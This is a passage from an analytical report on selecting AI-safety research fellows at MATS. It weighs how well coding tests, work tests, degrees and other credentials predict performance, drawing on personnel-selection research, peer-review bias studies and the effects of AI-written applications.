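Of the four parts of the mentor evaluation, research execution matters most to someone looking for research ability. Coding scores had almost no correlation with it (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in the three cohorts). Their correlations with commitment to the mission were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. MATS describes all these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the ones for commitment are negative in every cohort, and two of them aren't small. Perhaps reviewers admitted some excellent programmers who cared less about AI safety, and turned down weaker programmers who cared equally little. This explanation is a guess, and because these are the 3 most striking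 of 12 correlations, some of the pattern could be chance.

In cohort 10.0, 87 applicants to a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI finished a five-hour research engineering task, which gave MATS an independent measure of engineering skill. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.15 between the coding test and the task, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.36. The correlation was +0.05 for the composite score (−0.17 to +0.26) and −0.17 for the mathematics mark (−0.37 to +0.05). The coding test may measure a little of what a longer engineering task measures, but 87 people aren't enough to be sure. Cohort 10.0 also took a different version of the coding test.

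In the same cohort, coding scores had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting which last-stage applicants a stream would rank, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* Adding coding scores to the composite score raised its AUC by only 0.011, and the interval for that gain includes zero.

### Education and the rest of the application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses models that combine several facts about each fellow. The models for all three cohorts include education level, the coding score and counts of skills at different levels of experience. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, they also include reviewers' ratings of research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

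These features explained 8% of the variation in mentor evaluations in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. MATS writes that they explained less than 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for 8.0 and 9.0.

Even so, the lower figure may be nearer the truth. A regression always finds some pattern in the people it is fitted to, including patterns that are pure chance. If k features have nothing to do with the outcome, a regression on n people will still explain, on average,

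k / (n − 1)

of the variation. MATS's description implies nine features for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 and between two and five for 7.0, where it had less information.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from irrelevant features | After the standard correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 4% to 9% | 0% to 4% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The results for cohort 7.0 therefore look no different from chance. Cohort 8.0 shows a real relationship, and cohort 9.0 falls somewhere between.

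MATS shows the weight of each feature in charts rather than tables, and says that none was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. We can still work out a limit for education in cohort 7.0, because adding features to a regression never lowers the share of variance it explains. Education alone can't have explained more than 8% among those 57 fellows, so its correlation was between −0.28 and 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 would still be useful, since the better educated of two fellows would come out ahead about 59% of the time, but the real figure could be anywhere in that range. The models for the other two cohorts include the reviewers' ratings, so the limit on education is too high to be informative.

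Reviewers' judgement of an application seems to predict mentor evaluations better than a count of the skills on the CV. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four ratings on their own explained 16% of the variation in mentor evaluations among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 18% among 59 fellows in cohort 9.0. MATS also had a language model read each CV and count the skills that the applicant knew slightly, had used or had mastered. These three counts explained 5% and 6%, while three irrelevant numbers would have explained about 4% and 5% by chance. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to the automated method, because in cohort 10.0 the language model also produced detailed marks that MATS didn't recreate for earlier fellows.

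A degree is more like the counts than the ratings, but the reviewers presumably also saw each applicant's education. If they rated people with PhDs higher for research independence, some of the 16% and 18% reflects the PhD.

### Which fellows went on to publish

MATS also tried to predict whether a fellow would have a publication after the programme. Its models reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. Reviewers' ratings of applicants' publication records contributed most to the predictions in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the two cohorts that had these ratings.

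We would expect people who had already published to be more likely to publish again. Some may also have arrived with a paper nearly finished, especially in cohort 9.0, whose fellows had had little time to publish anything new. Still, the most consistent signal in the records is this rating of research output rather than a credential.

MATS acknowledges that the AUCs are too high, because it tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build the model. Brass and colleagues avoided this problem in their MD-PhD study by setting some people aside for testing.

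The effect can be very large with so few fellows. The model for cohort 9.0 covered 87 fellows, of whom 13 had published. An ordinary model fitted to the same fellows with nine features unrelated to publishing would use whichever combination of those features happened to separate the 13 from the other 74. A rough calculation puts its average AUC on those fellows at about 0.75, and MATS's figure for the cohort is 0.753. The exact number depends on the type of model, but an AUC of that size is weak evidence that the features would predict publishing among new applicants. The model for cohort 8.0 covered only 21 fellows, of whom 10 had published.

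Only 21 fellows appear under 8.0 because MATS lists people under the last cohort they took part in. Another 75 appear under 8.1, presumably because they stayed for an extension, and 63% of them had published, compared with 48% of the 21. If MATS extended the more promising fellows, the model for 8.0 mainly covers those it had not selected for an extension.

Publishing also depends on what the fellowship does for people, and a place at MATS has become a credential in itself. The 123 alumni who chose to answer a survey most often credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV, not new skills, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*.

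### Measures of success that barely agree

Mentor evaluations are also flawed, because one overall impression accounts for most of the variation in the four scores. So if a coding test predicts neither research execution nor domain skill, that is closer to one negative result than two.

Fellows' evaluation scores are also close together. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.2 to 7.5 for the four cohorts from 6.0 to 9.0, and in cohort 8.0 the middle half of fellows scored between 6.6 and 7.75. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so many mentors must score only one or two people. If one mentor gives a 7 for work that another would give an 8, that difference alone could move a fellow in cohort 8.0 from the lower half to the top quarter.

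MATS has a third measure besides evaluations and publications. Each fellow writes a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that the grades correlated with mentor evaluations at +0.23 in cohort 7.0, +0.11 in 8.0 and +0.06 in 9.0. Their correlations with later publications ranged from −0.04 to +0.08.

Planning research, impressing a mentor and publishing may be different abilities, or the measures may be so noisy that they would barely agree even if they measured the same thing. Either way, a credential could predict one measure and appear not to predict another, so a selector has to decide which kind of success matters before asking whether PhDs predict it.

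### How educated the applicants are

MATS reports the education levels of everyone who completed an application.

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

From cohort 6.0 to 9.0, the share with doctoral education rose from 20% to 28%, and the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS, however, describes a trend towards applicants with fewer formal credentials.

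The apparent drop in the doctoral share to 8% in cohort 10.0 probably led MATS to that conclusion, but a quarter of that cohort is missing from the table. The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the missing applicants had doctoral education, to 33%, if all of them did, which would be higher than in any earlier cohort. The bachelor's and master's shares hardly changed, so most likely the new application form recorded doctorates differently or the analysis failed to recognise some of the answers.

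MATS doesn't give acceptance rates by education level, so we can't tell from these figures whether a doctorate helps people get in. An older account by MATS says that 10% of the fellows in one winter programme had a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree. Comparing that 10% with the 20% of applicants to cohort 6.0 listed as "doctoral" wouldn't show that people with PhDs did badly, because the figures come from different cohorts and "doctoral" may include people who were still studying for a PhD.

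### Why a useful credential can look useless among fellows

MATS can measure performance only for the people it admitted, and admission changes how a credential relates to performance, partly through range restriction. If nearly everyone admitted has a high coding score, the scores can't distinguish between them.

The effect is visible within MATS's selection process. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of those who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants, a ratio of 2.4. Among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was lower because earlier stages had removed the weakest first-time applicants, leaving a group more like the returning ones, not because having applied before had become less informative about people in general.

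Selectors can also weaken the relationship by taking the credential into account. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a certain credential. Of those 200, 60 (30%) would make strong researchers, compared with 120 (15%) of the 800 without it. Applicants with the credential are therefore twice as likely to be strong.

The selectors also read everyone's work and can judge it by either of two standards. The lenient standard lets through 80% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones. The strict standard lets through 40% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones. Because the selectors trust the credential, they apply the lenient standard to people who have it and the strict standard to everyone else.

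| Group | Strong applicants admitted | Weak applicants admitted | Strong as a share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential, lenient bar | 48 of 60 | 42 of 140 | 48 of 90 (53%) |
| Without the credential, strict bar | 48 of 120 | 34 of 680 | 48 of 82 (59%) |

Applicants with the credential were twice as likely to be strong, but among the 172 people admitted, those with the credential did slightly worse. An analyst who saw only the admitted group might wrongly conclude that the credential is worthless or even a bad sign.

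The result depends on the two groups facing different bars. If the selectors had applied the lenient bar to everyone, they would have admitted 96 strong and 204 weak applicants without the credential. Only 32% of that group would have been strong, compared with 53% of people with the credential, so the analyst would have seen that it was informative.

To judge whether the selectors trusted the credential too much, we need to look at the people who got in only because their bar was lenient, rather than at the 53% and 59%. Among applicants with the credential, the lenient bar let in 24 strong and 35 weak people whom the strict bar would have kept out, so 41% of them were strong. Lowering the bar for everyone else would have added 48 strong and 170 weak people, or 22% strong. A selector with a few spare places would have done better to stay lenient towards people with the credential, even though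 they did worse on average.

MATS's mentors may well have accepted applicants with poor coding scores because they had strong research experience, as PhD admissions committees may do for applicants with weak test scores. Coding scores could then be uncorrelated with performance among fellows, even if they predicted performance among applicants.

### What the weak correlations rule out

People can blame almost any disappointing result on range restriction, so it helps to estimate how much of this one it could explain. Suppose coding scores and performance correlated at 0.3 among all applicants, and selection halved the spread of scores. The correlation among fellows would then be about 0.16. If half of the variation in mentor evaluations were also noise, it would fall to about 0.11.

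The pooled result for the coding test has an upper limit of about 0.06, so a narrower spread of scores and noisy mentor ratings probably wouldn't be enough to hide a correlation of 0.3. Either the true correlation is lower, or reviewers accepted lower coding scores from applicants who were strong in other ways. It's unclear which, because MATS hasn't published how fellows with low coding scores compared with the others when they applied.

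A good predictor can still be detected in a highly selected group. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found that admission test scores still predicted first-year grades among students at several of the most selective American colleges. On a common scale, the relationship was four times as steep as for high-school grades. First-year grades test a predictor more fairly than a mentor evaluation does, because they combine several teachers' marks on work much like school work.

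The MATS results count against ranking fellows by their coding scores. Among people good enough to get in, a higher score is almost no help in predicting how well someone will do. By analogy, a selector choosing between two promising applicants shouldn't give much weight to one having won more programming contests, though an IOI medal is far rarer than a good score on a commercial test.

MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, on the grounds that it didn't predict performance in three cohorts. But nearly all the evidence is about people whom reviewers accepted after seeing their scores, so it doesn't show that MATS could ignore coding ability without any loss. If a fellowship stopped checking whether applicants could program, it might admit people who can't, and nobody has measured how they would do. The test could still help identify applicants who would struggle,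 even if it doesn't help reviewers choose between good programmers.

The records rule out much less for education. With 55 to 67 fellows in a cohort, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from zero, and most correlations for credentials in ordinary jobs are smaller than that. The limit of 0.28 in cohort 7.0 makes it unlikely that a PhD strongly predicted which fellows impressed their mentors, but a PhD could still have been modestly helpful, useless or slightly harmful. The limit does not apply to applicants whom MATS turned down.

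MATS could find out more with little effort. It already has the education level and outcome of most applications, so it could publish acceptance rates for people with and without doctorates. It could also hide degrees, employers and test scores from reviewers for a few places in each cohort, or fill those places by lottery from everyone who passes a basic check. Fewer than a dozen people a year would get in this way, but they would be the only fellows whose credentials hadn't helped them get in. After several cohorts, the scores their mentors gave them would be more informative than another regression on the other fellows.

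## What credentials add once an applicant's work has been seen

Once a selector has read an applicant's work, a credential helps only if it provides information that the work doesn't, such as whether the applicant will keep working on a project that has been failing for six months. A credential can therefore predict research output and still be no use to that selector.

### When a second measure helps

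With two measures, incremental validity has a simple formula. Call the correlation between the work test and later performance w, the correlation between the credential and performance c, and the correlation between the credential and the test b. A selector who adds the credential to the test can account for an extra share of the variation in performance equal to

(c − wb)² / (1 − b²)

Suppose w is 0.33, a realistic figure for work tests in ordinary jobs, and c is 0.10, the figure for years of education. The test alone accounts for 11% of the variation in performance. If b is zero, the credential adds one percentage point. If b is 0.3, wb is also about 0.10, and the credential adds nothing. If b is 0.5, the selector should count the credential slightly against an applicant, because among applicants with the same test score, those with the credential would tend to perform slightly worse.

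A more informative credential, with c at 0.3, would account for 9% of the variation by itself. With b at 0.5, it would add only 2.4 percentage points to what the test accounts for.

### Which selection methods predict job performance

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated how well common selection methods predict performance in ordinary jobs. It revised a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter with more than 6,500 citations. The correlations below come from a follow-up for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column applies Dunlap's formula to the new estimates.

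| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer of two people performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

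In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed standard. Alignment programmes call a work sample a work test. The table has no row for degrees. Its closest measure to a credential is years of experience, which predicts almost nothing.

Many of the estimates fell because Sackett and colleagues corrected differently for range restriction. The correction depends on how much more alike employees are than applicants, which researchers can measure only in studies that tested applicants and then followed the people hired. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen by some other method. Earlier reviewers took the large correction from the studies of applicants and applied it to every study.

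The mistake makes a big difference. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores shrinks to 0.60 of its original size, and a correlation of 0.20 among employees implies about 0.32 among applicants. If the employer instead hires on something that correlates with the test at 0.5, Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread stays at 0.90 or more of its original size unless the employer hires fewer than about one applicant in ten. At 0.90, a correlation of 0.20 among employees implies only about 0.22 among applicants.

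Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can still matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can if the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer and chose them by something very similar to the measure under study, but they think this is rare. It may be more common in alignment, since MATS accepts about 6% of applicants.

The estimate for cognitive ability has fallen further. Griebe and colleagues pooled 113 studies from this century and got 0.23. They suspect the estimate fell because manufacturing jobs declined and teamwork grew.

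Sackett and colleagues also give a real example of incremental validity. They combined six methods into one prediction: a cognitive ability test, a structured interview, scored biographical questions, and tests of conscientiousness, integrity and situational judgement. The combination correlated with performance at 0.61, or 0.56 without the ability test. The ability test therefore added only 0.05, although its own correlation with performance was 0.31. Situational judgement tests, in which applicants choose how to respond to a described problem at work, correlate with performance at 0.26 on their own but got a negative weight in the combination.

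### How far ordinary jobs resemble research

Sackett and colleagues conclude that measures designed for a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. This favours reading an applicant's research over relying on a degree. But how well a measure predicts varies widely between settings. The average correlation for structured interviews is 0.42, with the middle 80% of settings ranging from 0.18 to 0.66, so a selector can't assume that hastily written questions will reach the average.

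Work samples also suit people who already know how to do the job. Sackett and colleagues advise against relying on them for entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A fellowship is partly training, and a newcomer who has never run an interpretability experiment may do badly on a test but learn fast. Cognitive ability has long been a strong predictor of how well people learn in training, but when Sackett and colleagues wrote, nobody had re-examined that evidence for the same error.

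Psychologists distinguish the best people can do from what they typically do. People who know they are being assessed will usually try hard for an afternoon. Research over a year depends much more on steady effort, which a short work test hardly measures. A finished thesis or two years of good work at a company is therefore more likely to add information beyond the work test than an olympiad medal, which a contestant wins in two days of maximum effort.

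### Work tests in alignment selection

MATS's advice to applicants gives Nanda's 12-hour task as an example of a work test. The task is unusually close to the job because applicants choose their own question. Weak evidence suggests that it finds people whom an application score would miss. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 of Nanda's trainees whose scores were too low to pass Stage 2 but whom MATS advanced anyway. At least one stream ranked 57% of them, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at Stage 3. But most of those rankings came through Nanda's own process, so they mainly show that he disagreed with the score after seeing more of these people's work, and don't show that he was right.

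Other streams could use a shorter test of research taste, in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test. Its AUC for predicting whether a stream would rank an applicant was 0.63 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.69), compared with 0.62 for the composite application score among the same people. Streams ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below expectations.

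The taste test and the composite had a correlation of only 0.03, so they seem to measure different things. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the two together had an AUC of 0.67, close to the 0.68 we would expect from two unrelated measures of this strength if scores followed bell curves. Adding the taste test to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, about four times the gain from the coding test, but the interval runs from −0.005 to +0.095. Mentors may also have looked at the taste scores when they ranked people, which would make the test seem more predictive than it is.

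A writing test for policy and governance applicants did worse. In MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the 16 applicants whom streams ranked and the 66 whom they didn't both averaged 3.2, but MATS writes that the ranked group scored visibly higher.

All of these results concern which applicants mentors wanted, because cohort 10.0 had only just begun when MATS did the analysis. A more independent check is the five-hour engineering take-home that Anthropic and OpenAI set for their joint stream. The composite barely correlated with scores on it (0.05 among 87 people). MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the six people who received offers averaged about 32 on the take-home, while the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test averaged 22. The stream therefore seems to have relied heavily on take-home performance, which the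 composite could not predict.

That null result is weaker than it sounds, partly because all 87 had passed several earlier stages and the stream had picked them from about 600 people, so their composite scores were similar. The composite also gives half its weight to research skills, which an engineering task may not need. The result suggests that an application score is a poor substitute for a take-home among strong applicants, but not that it is useless for deciding who should take one. MATS hasn't reported whether an applicant's degree would improve on either test.

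### How a famous name changes the mark

So far we have assumed that selectors judge the work on its merits before considering the credential. In practice they often see both at once, and a famous name can affect what they think of the work.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, tested this at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, and only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group, so the same work got marks with and without the names.

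An earlier version of the paper, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), reports that seeing the authors' names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 40% chance of a positive review from someone who couldn't see the names, the chance would rise to about 52% for a famous author, 51% for a top university and 58% for a top company.

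Names also influenced which papers reviewers bid to review before the conference organisers assigned them. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* reports that reviewers who could see the names made about 22% fewer bids than those who could not, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. A mentor with a hundred applications may similarly read the ones from famous places more carefully.

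The reviewers who saw the names may have been reasonable to consider them, since it can be sensible to trust an experienced group more when a paper lacks the detail needed to check a result. But a selector who lets the name raise the mark, and then gives extra credit for the name, counts the same evidence twice. In the earlier invented example, a credential that doubled the odds raised an applicant's chance of doing well from 50% to 67%. Doubling the odds again would raise it to 80%, although the selector has learned nothing new.

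Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarises a later study in which hiding authors' names reduced bias towards prestigious authors less than the researchers had expected. Reviewers also disagreed more about the same paper when they couldn't see who wrote it. They may have judged less reliably, or reviewers who saw the names may have agreed partly because they were reacting to the same names.

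A selector can use the information in a credential without letting it affect how the work is marked. An administrator removes names, universities and employers from the work, and two people mark it independently. They see the credential only after recording their marks, and then adjust the result by an amount they agreed in advance. The selector could later use the records to check whether the adjustment had improved the predictions.

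This works better for a standard task than for past research, because a specialist may recognise a paper or guess the laboratory from its methods. It also takes some discipline, because the agreed adjustment will occasionally produce a result everyone dislikes.

### When AI tools write the application

Selectors have a new reason to look at credentials, because applicants can now use a language model to produce a polished application and much of a take-home task in minutes. A degree awarded in 2021 was earned before language models could do this kind of work.

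Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the short written proposals that workers submit with their bids for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chance of being chosen as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. After people adopted language models, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish.

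Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data from the same site to study how employers responded after the launch of a tool that wrote proposals automatically. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, even for proposals written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. The correlation between hearing back and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the site, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, but consider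 this result preliminary.

Employers turned to something like a credential once they could no longer trust the writing, but that doesn't show it was a good substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's model, the characteristics employers could see, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. The simulated market became less meritocratic largely because employers had so little else to go on. A PhD may be more informative about research than a star rating is about freelance coding, but a selector still has to show that it is, and can't assume so just because cover letters became less reliable.

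Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI tools can blur or sharpen the differences between applicants, depending on the conditions. On Freelancer.com, the workers who had tailored their proposals least gained the most from the new AI tool, so the differences shrank. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models help weaker applicants most, but those applicants didn't get more interviews because the improvements came in standardised parts of the letter that mattered less to recruiters. In a research task, able applicants might benefit more from AI tools than weak ones, just as the organisations MATS interviewed thought senior engineers benefited more than less senior ones.

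### AI use among MATS applicants

MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37% of 2,104 applicants had at least one answer that Pangram marked as very likely AI-generated. The share varied from 7% for one of the writing samples to about half for the technical governance questions. MATS notes that Pangram may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI only for editing.

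Applicants whose text was flagged as AI-generated did somewhat worse. On the question that most people answered, which asked them to rank AI risks, streams ranked 5.1% of those with AI-generated answers and 9.7% of those who had written their own. Reviewers may have marked AI-generated answers down, or people who rely on a language model for their reasoning may be weaker applicants. MATS can't tell which, and recommends a clearer policy on AI use.

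The research-taste test provides stronger evidence for the worry about take-home tasks. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI tools. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average of the 55 people in the top tier. MATS says streams disregarded these scores, and only three of the 24 were ranked. But streams could do this only for the people MATS caught. If another 24 had misused AI tools undetected and scored similarly, they could have made up nearly half of the top tier.

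Human graders may get better at spotting text written with language models, as they did at a Ghanaian non-profit that selects graduates to teach in rural schools. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) estimates that about 60% of the non-profit's applicants used language models for their essays. Graders at first gave those essays much higher marks, but the gap halved as they read more and grew more sceptical.

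It isn't clear that this scepticism helped. When GPT-4 alone selected applicants for interviews, with no penalty for AI-written text, the share of applicants the organisation eventually hired was 11 percentage points higher than with human graders. Part of the gain could have come from more people reaching interviews, since the organisation invited 71% of applicants in the experiment and usually invites about half.

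The case for credentials also gets weaker with time, because a newcomer who started university in 2023 may have written essays, code and a thesis with AI help. A list of recent workshop papers may not show what someone can do alone either. Closed examinations and oral defences still do, so selectors will increasingly need to know how a university assessed its students.

### Watching applicants work

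A selector who can't trust a take-home task can watch applicants work instead. The easiest change is to keep the task and discuss it afterwards, asking how a different assumption would affect the result or requesting a small change to the code. Applicants who understood the work can respond, even if they used AI tools sensibly to do it, but those who copied the answer will probably struggle.

If the assessor asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers in the same way, the discussion is a structured interview, the best predictor in Sackett and colleagues' table. But half an hour with each of the 804 people who reached Stage 3 of cohort 10.0 would take about 400 hours. Interviewing only the 200 with the best take-homes would take 100.

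Supervised tests are cheaper to run in large numbers. A selector can ban AI tools during the test, or allow them and watch how people use them, which is closer to how many researchers now work. But a short supervised test can't include a problem that takes days to understand, and attendance is a problem when the test is held in person. The Ghanaian organisation runs an assessment day with a problem-solving exercise, group work, mock teaching and an interview. Different assessors run the day, and the essay grades no longer count. Only 247 of the 494 people invited during the experiment came. Awuah and colleagues say that many applicants generally can't attend because the organisation often sets the dates at short notice.

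Trial periods resemble the job most closely. METR's in-person trial lasts about two days, Nanda's research sprint lasts two weeks, and some organisations told MATS about trials of around four weeks. Over several weeks, an assessor can see an applicant's typical effort as well as their best, and how they respond when an experiment fails. The assessor would then have little reason to give any further weight to a famous university or employer. But even four weeks is too short to find out whether someone can direct a project for three years, so a PhD could still provide useful evidence when the job is to lead research.

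## Who is left out, and what different screening rules would cost

Requiring a credential excludes everyone who lacks it. Some tried to earn it and failed. Others never had much chance, because their country didn't send a team to the olympiad or their family couldn't pay for a long education. For a selector, it matters how many strong applicants are in the second group and how much it would cost to find them.

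### Unequal chances to earn a credential

High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population, but they supplied 48% of IMO participants and 64% of gold medallists from 1981 to 2000, according to Agarwal and Gaule. People there were about ten times as likely to win gold as people elsewhere. The contest's rules explain part of this, since a country of a billion people can't send more students than a country of one million.

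The gap continues after the contest. Agarwal and Gaule compared participants from the same year, adjusting for their scores. Those from low-income countries later produced about 29% fewer mathematics publications and received about 43% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule report these differences as 34% and 56% because they treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large gaps. Participants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD, a large gap when only 22% of all participants earned one.

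Agarwal and Gaule don't know why this happens. In poorer countries, students may train harder for the contest because a medal can get them into a good university, so the same score might reflect less ability. But richer countries probably have better training camps and materials. Poorer countries also tend to have worse universities, and people who need money may choose better-paid work over a doctorate. Medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than other medallists to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs.

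A selector should therefore count a missing PhD less heavily against an olympiad medallist from a poor country than against one who grew up near several good universities.

Opportunities differ a lot within rich countries too. *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (Ellison and Swanson, 2016) examines the AMC 12, the first contest in selecting the American IMO team. Only about 10% of American high schools offered it, although Ellison and Swanson guess that about half of high-achieving students attended a school that did. In their main sample of 1,984 public schools that took part in 2007, only 211 students scored at least 120 out of 150, so at least 89% of the schools had no student at that level.

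Schools with similar pupils also had very different results. Ellison and Swanson estimated how many pupils at each school would reach a lower cutoff of 100 points, given the school's size and the education, income and ethnicity of the local population. Reaching that cutoff is about as hard as getting a perfect score on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admission test. About 11% of schools produced high scorers at more than twice the expected rate, and 1% at more than five times the expected rate. Another 32% produced them at less than half the average rate.

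The unexplained differences between schools probably don't come only from some schools persuading more of their best students to enter. The differences were even larger at 120 points, and Ellison and Swanson think nearly all the students who could reach that score were already taking part. The same schools differed much less in perfect scores on ordinary admission tests, which suggests that they differed mainly in how much advanced mathematics they taught. Several of the most surprisingly successful schools had a long-serving "star" teacher. Ellison and Swanson conclude that many more students could have reached this level at a different school.

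Few women compete at the highest level. According to the IMO's *Results*, 69 of the 630 contestants in 2025 were women, or 11%. The share was 7% in 2000 and has stayed close to 11% over the past decade, with a high of 13% in 2024. Girls made up 15% of the students who scored at least 100 in Ellison and Swanson's sample.

Admission to a famous university depends partly on family income. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) linked admissions data from several Ivy Plus colleges to tax records and test scores. Children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy Plus college as middle-class children with comparable scores. Two-thirds of the gap arose because colleges admitted the richer children at higher rates, and the rest because those children were more likely to apply and to accept a place. Leading public universities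 didn't admit rich applicants at higher rates.

The colleges favoured children of alumni, recruited athletes and applicants with non-academic achievements. None of these advantages was associated with better results after college, whereas test scores predicted those results well.

The university's name is still some evidence of ability. Opportunity Insights (2023), a research group that published figures from an earlier version of the study, estimated that these preferences brought in 114 extra students from the richest 1% in a class of 1,650, or about 7%. A selector who trusts the name will overrate few graduates for this reason. The same selector will also overlook people who had equally good scores and went elsewhere, which is a bigger problem.

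One admission decision can also lead to several credentials. Chetty and colleagues estimated the effect of attending an Ivy Plus college by using the somewhat arbitrary decisions colleges make about waitlisted applicants. Compared with attending an average leading public university, it nearly doubled a student's chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm. When a CV lists a famous college, graduate school and employer, the first partly caused the other two, so they are not three independent judgements.

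### Gender and race among MATS applicants

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares how often men and women passed the mentors' bar, meaning they received an offer or a place on the waiting list. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, MATS had to approximate this outcome. Readers can calculate the shares of women from MATS's counts.

| Cohort | Applicants with a recorded gender | Women among them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
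|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. Across all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. Given these data, the true rate for women could be anywhere from about two percentage points below the rate for men to about two above it. Cohort 10.0 was the first with central and partly blind reviewing, but its difference between men and women is small enough to be chance.

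The table covers only 54% to 62% of the completed applications in each cohort, and the shares would be wrong if men and women left the question blank at different rates. Similar pass rates also don't show that MATS treated equally able people equally, because the women who applied might have been stronger or weaker on average than the men.

We can learn even less about race. MATS warns that most of its estimates are very uncertain because the groups are small, and many applicants to cohort 9.0 have no race on record. The analysis doesn't cover family income, which mattered in Chetty and colleagues' study, or the country where people grew up, which mattered in Agarwal and Gaule's.

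Women make up 31% of the applicants in the latest row but about 11% of recent IMO contestants. If the contestants who apply to MATS have the same gender mix as IMO contestants overall, a fellowship that considered only them would cut the share of women in its pool by about two-thirds.

Some people also worry that researchers with similar backgrounds will have similar ideas, which would matter in alignment because people disagree about which problems are worth solving. But two people with the same degree can favour completely different approaches, and people from different fields may have read the same few papers before applying. A fellowship that wants a range of ideas can look for it directly in applicants' research proposals. MATS does something similar when it chooses mentors, by considering the diversity of their research.

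### Applicants who reached the last stage by other routes

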